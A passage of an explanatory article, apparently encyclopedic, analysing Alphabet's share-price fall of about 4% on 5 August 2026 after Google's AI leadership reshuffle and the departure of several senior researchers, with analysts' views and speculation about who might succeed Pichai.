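Some of the fall may have been unrelated to Alphabet. The S&P 500 had gained nearly 6% in four days, and Briefing.com's closing *Stock Market Update* said some investors were taking profits. An Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026) noted that shares of several big technology companies fell. The usual way to estimate the company-specific part of a fall is to subtract the market's move, which assumes the stock would otherwise have moved with the market.

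| Compared with | Its move on 5 August | Alphabet's extra fall, in percentage points | Extra fall in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.2% | 3.9 | $175 billion |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.8% | 3.2 | $145 billion |
| Microsoft | −1.1% | 3.0 | $133 billion |
| Amazon | −1.7% | 2.3 | $105 billion |

The S&P 500 covers 500 large American companies, and the Nasdaq contains a larger share of technology companies. Alphabet is one of the largest members of both, so its own fall caused part of their decline. Subtracting the whole decline from Alphabet's fall therefore slightly understates the effect on Alphabet. Microsoft and Amazon are closer competitors, but each also had news of its own.

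The timing suggests that the effect was towards the upper end of these estimates. At 12:25 p.m., when Alphabet's shares were already down 4%, the S&P 500 was still slightly up. The effect may have been larger than the day's fall. If the shares were still at their high just before noon, they lost 5.8% between then and the close.

### What investors may have been reacting to

Share prices depend on what investors expect a company to earn. A sudden fall after an announcement suggests that investors, on balance, found the news worse than they had expected. They may have been wrong, and the price alone does not show which part of the news worried them.

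Pichai announced Hassabis's move and Dean's departure in the same memo, and both Reuters and Fortune reminded readers that day that Gemini 3.5 Pro was late. Briefing.com attributed the fall in the share price to Dean's departure and did not mention Hassabis, but its writers could not know why each investor had sold.

An earlier fall in Alphabet's shares suggests that the departures alone could have been enough to cause the August fall. On Monday 22 June, after Shazeer and Jumper had announced that they were joining rivals, the shares closed down around 5%. IBTimes UK's *Google Loses Top AI Talent to Rivals* called this the company's steepest one-day fall since May 2025. The shares fell further that day than they did in August, even though Google had not changed the head of its AI laboratory that day.

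IBTimes UK put the June loss in Alphabet's market value at $264 billion. If that was a 5% fall, Alphabet would have been worth about $5.3 trillion beforehand, more than it was worth at the past year's highest share price, $409. The fall was therefore probably somewhat more than 5%, or the dollar figure is too high.

Investors also had reasons to react less strongly in August than in June. They already knew that senior researchers were leaving, and Google had a stake in the company its researchers were founding, whereas in June it had lost people directly to OpenAI and Anthropic.

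The value of four people's work does not easily explain the size of the August fall on its own. Investors were reportedly discussing a valuation of about $10 billion for Discovery Loop that month, and Alphabet's market value fell by 18 times as much in a day. Dean and his colleagues may have been worth more inside Google, where an improvement to Gemini or to a data centre reaches billions of users. But investors probably also took the departures as a sign that something was wrong with Google's AI work.

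The founders gave another explanation, with Ghemawat telling Investing.com that they wanted to build "something differently than how things are built at Google right now". He said Google had designed its systems for search, advertising and huge consumer apps, while the founders needed specialised systems for research. Departing executives rarely criticise a company that is investing in them, so his explanation does not rule out doubts about Gemini.

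### Those who saw a serious loss

Brian Mulberry, chief market strategist at Zacks Investment Management, told Cai that Google had "a deep bench of talent" but that losing the four founders would "leave a mark for some time". He thought Google would struggle to get innovation and execution back on track, and that losing key contributors would make this harder. Barron's agreed that the departures could hurt Google's AI work, particularly in the near term, and added that people might see the changes as a reflection of Google's third place behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

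ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* connected the fall to wider concern about Google's position in AI. Pichai had tried to calm that concern in July, when Alphabet reported record results for its cloud business. Cai's *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* reported that some people in the industry wondered whether Google was giving up the race to build the best model, though his sources' accounts suggested it was not.

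Doubts about Gemini mattered more because Alphabet was spending so much. 刘 and 吕 reported that the company made $44.9 billion of capital investments in the second quarter of 2026, $5.9 billion more than the cash its operations brought in. It was Alphabet's first quarter of negative free cash flow since going public. The company also raised its planned capital spending for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

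Brian Therien, an analyst at the investment firm Edward Jones, wrote in a report quoted by the Associated Press that investors seemed to be moving from rewarding companies for spending on AI to assessing the revenue and earnings it could produce. SpaceX's shares fell 13.6% on the same day as Alphabet's, after SpaceX's quarterly report showed a sharp increase in AI spending. The delay to the flagship model gave investors good reason to worry about the return on $200 billion of spending.

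Investors could also see how much a leading model might earn. 刘 and 吕 cited SemiAnalysis estimates for June of annualised recurring revenue, which projects a company's current regular sales over a year. The estimates were $62 billion for Anthropic and $43.5 billion for OpenAI. Google Cloud's second-quarter revenue of $24.8 billion comes to about $99 billion a year, so by those estimates the two start-ups together were already selling slightly more than Google's whole cloud business. Anthropic earned 75% to 85% of its revenue from customers who connect their own software to its models. Many of those customers want a model for coding, which was Gemini's main weakness that summer.

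The comparison makes Google look weaker than it was, because Google also profits from Anthropic's growth as a shareholder and supplier.

### Those who thought investors had overreacted

Barton Crockett, an analyst at the investment bank Rosenblatt, called the August sell-off "a bit of a nervous reaction". He added that frontier models were only part of the story at Alphabet, according to a summary published alongside Kavout's *Alphabet's 4% Drop Masks AI Momentum Amidst Strategic Leadership Shift*. Alphabet's July results support his view, because revenue reached $119.8 billion in the second quarter even though Google had no current large model to sell.

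The investment research firm Morningstar had taken a similar view in June. Its *Alphabet*, published after Shazeer and Jumper left, called the fall in the share price a buying opportunity and kept the firm's fair value estimate at $433 a share. Morningstar still rated Alphabet's "economic moat", its lasting advantage over competitors, as wide. The estimate was about 20% above the closing price of $362 on 5 August. Raghunath listed a price target of $428, about 18% above that closing price.

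These targets are weak evidence about the reshuffle. Morningstar set its fair value before August, and analysts base their targets on years of expected profits from search, YouTube and cloud computing as well as AI. Still, the 4% fall was small compared with the existing gap between the share price and what some analysts thought the company was worth.

Insider Monkey's *Jim Cramer Didn’t Think Alphabet Inc. (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Should Have Been Sold* reported that Cramer, an American television presenter who comments on shares, also opposed selling Alphabet after a major AI executive left. Alphabet was already one of his favourite stocks.

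Martin Peers of The Information also dismissed the fall, because he thought the announcement had mostly made an existing arrangement official. This is a good argument against selling over Hassabis's move, but it does not apply to the loss of the four founders.

Investors who cared mainly about revenue might have welcomed Kavukcuoglu's promotion if Google had announced it without the departures. A source with direct knowledge told Cai that people expected Kavukcuoglu to make Gemini more product-oriented. Hassabis, by contrast, had once made winning a Nobel Prize a business objective for DeepMind, according to three people familiar with that effort.

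Gemini's recovery in the autumn supported the optimists' view, although Google had begun Gemini 4 before the four founders left. Worry about spending continued because Alphabet's free cash flow was negative again in the third quarter, 虎嗅网 reported in October.

### Who might succeed Pichai

Peers's column was headlined "What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession". Pichai had been Google's CEO since 2015 and Alphabet's since 2019, and he did not suggest in his August memo that he planned to leave.

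The reshuffle made Hassabis less likely to become the next head of Alphabet. He had just given up his largest management job, and running Alphabet would leave him even less time for science than running Google DeepMind did, because its head must deal with advertising, regulators and quarterly results.

Kavukcuoglu gained the most from the change, and Constantin reported that some people expect him to become CEO one day. But he has little experience running a business. Pichai managed Chrome and Android before becoming CEO, while Kavukcuoglu has spent most of his career in research and does not control Google's search, advertising, YouTube or cloud businesses.

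The preferences of Google's founders will matter more than those of outside investors. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control roughly half of Alphabet's votes through a special class of shares, so the board is unlikely to appoint a CEO they oppose. If Brin backs Kavukcuoglu as head of Google DeepMind, as one of Cai's sources said, that is a considerable advantage, but Brin might not want him to run the whole company.
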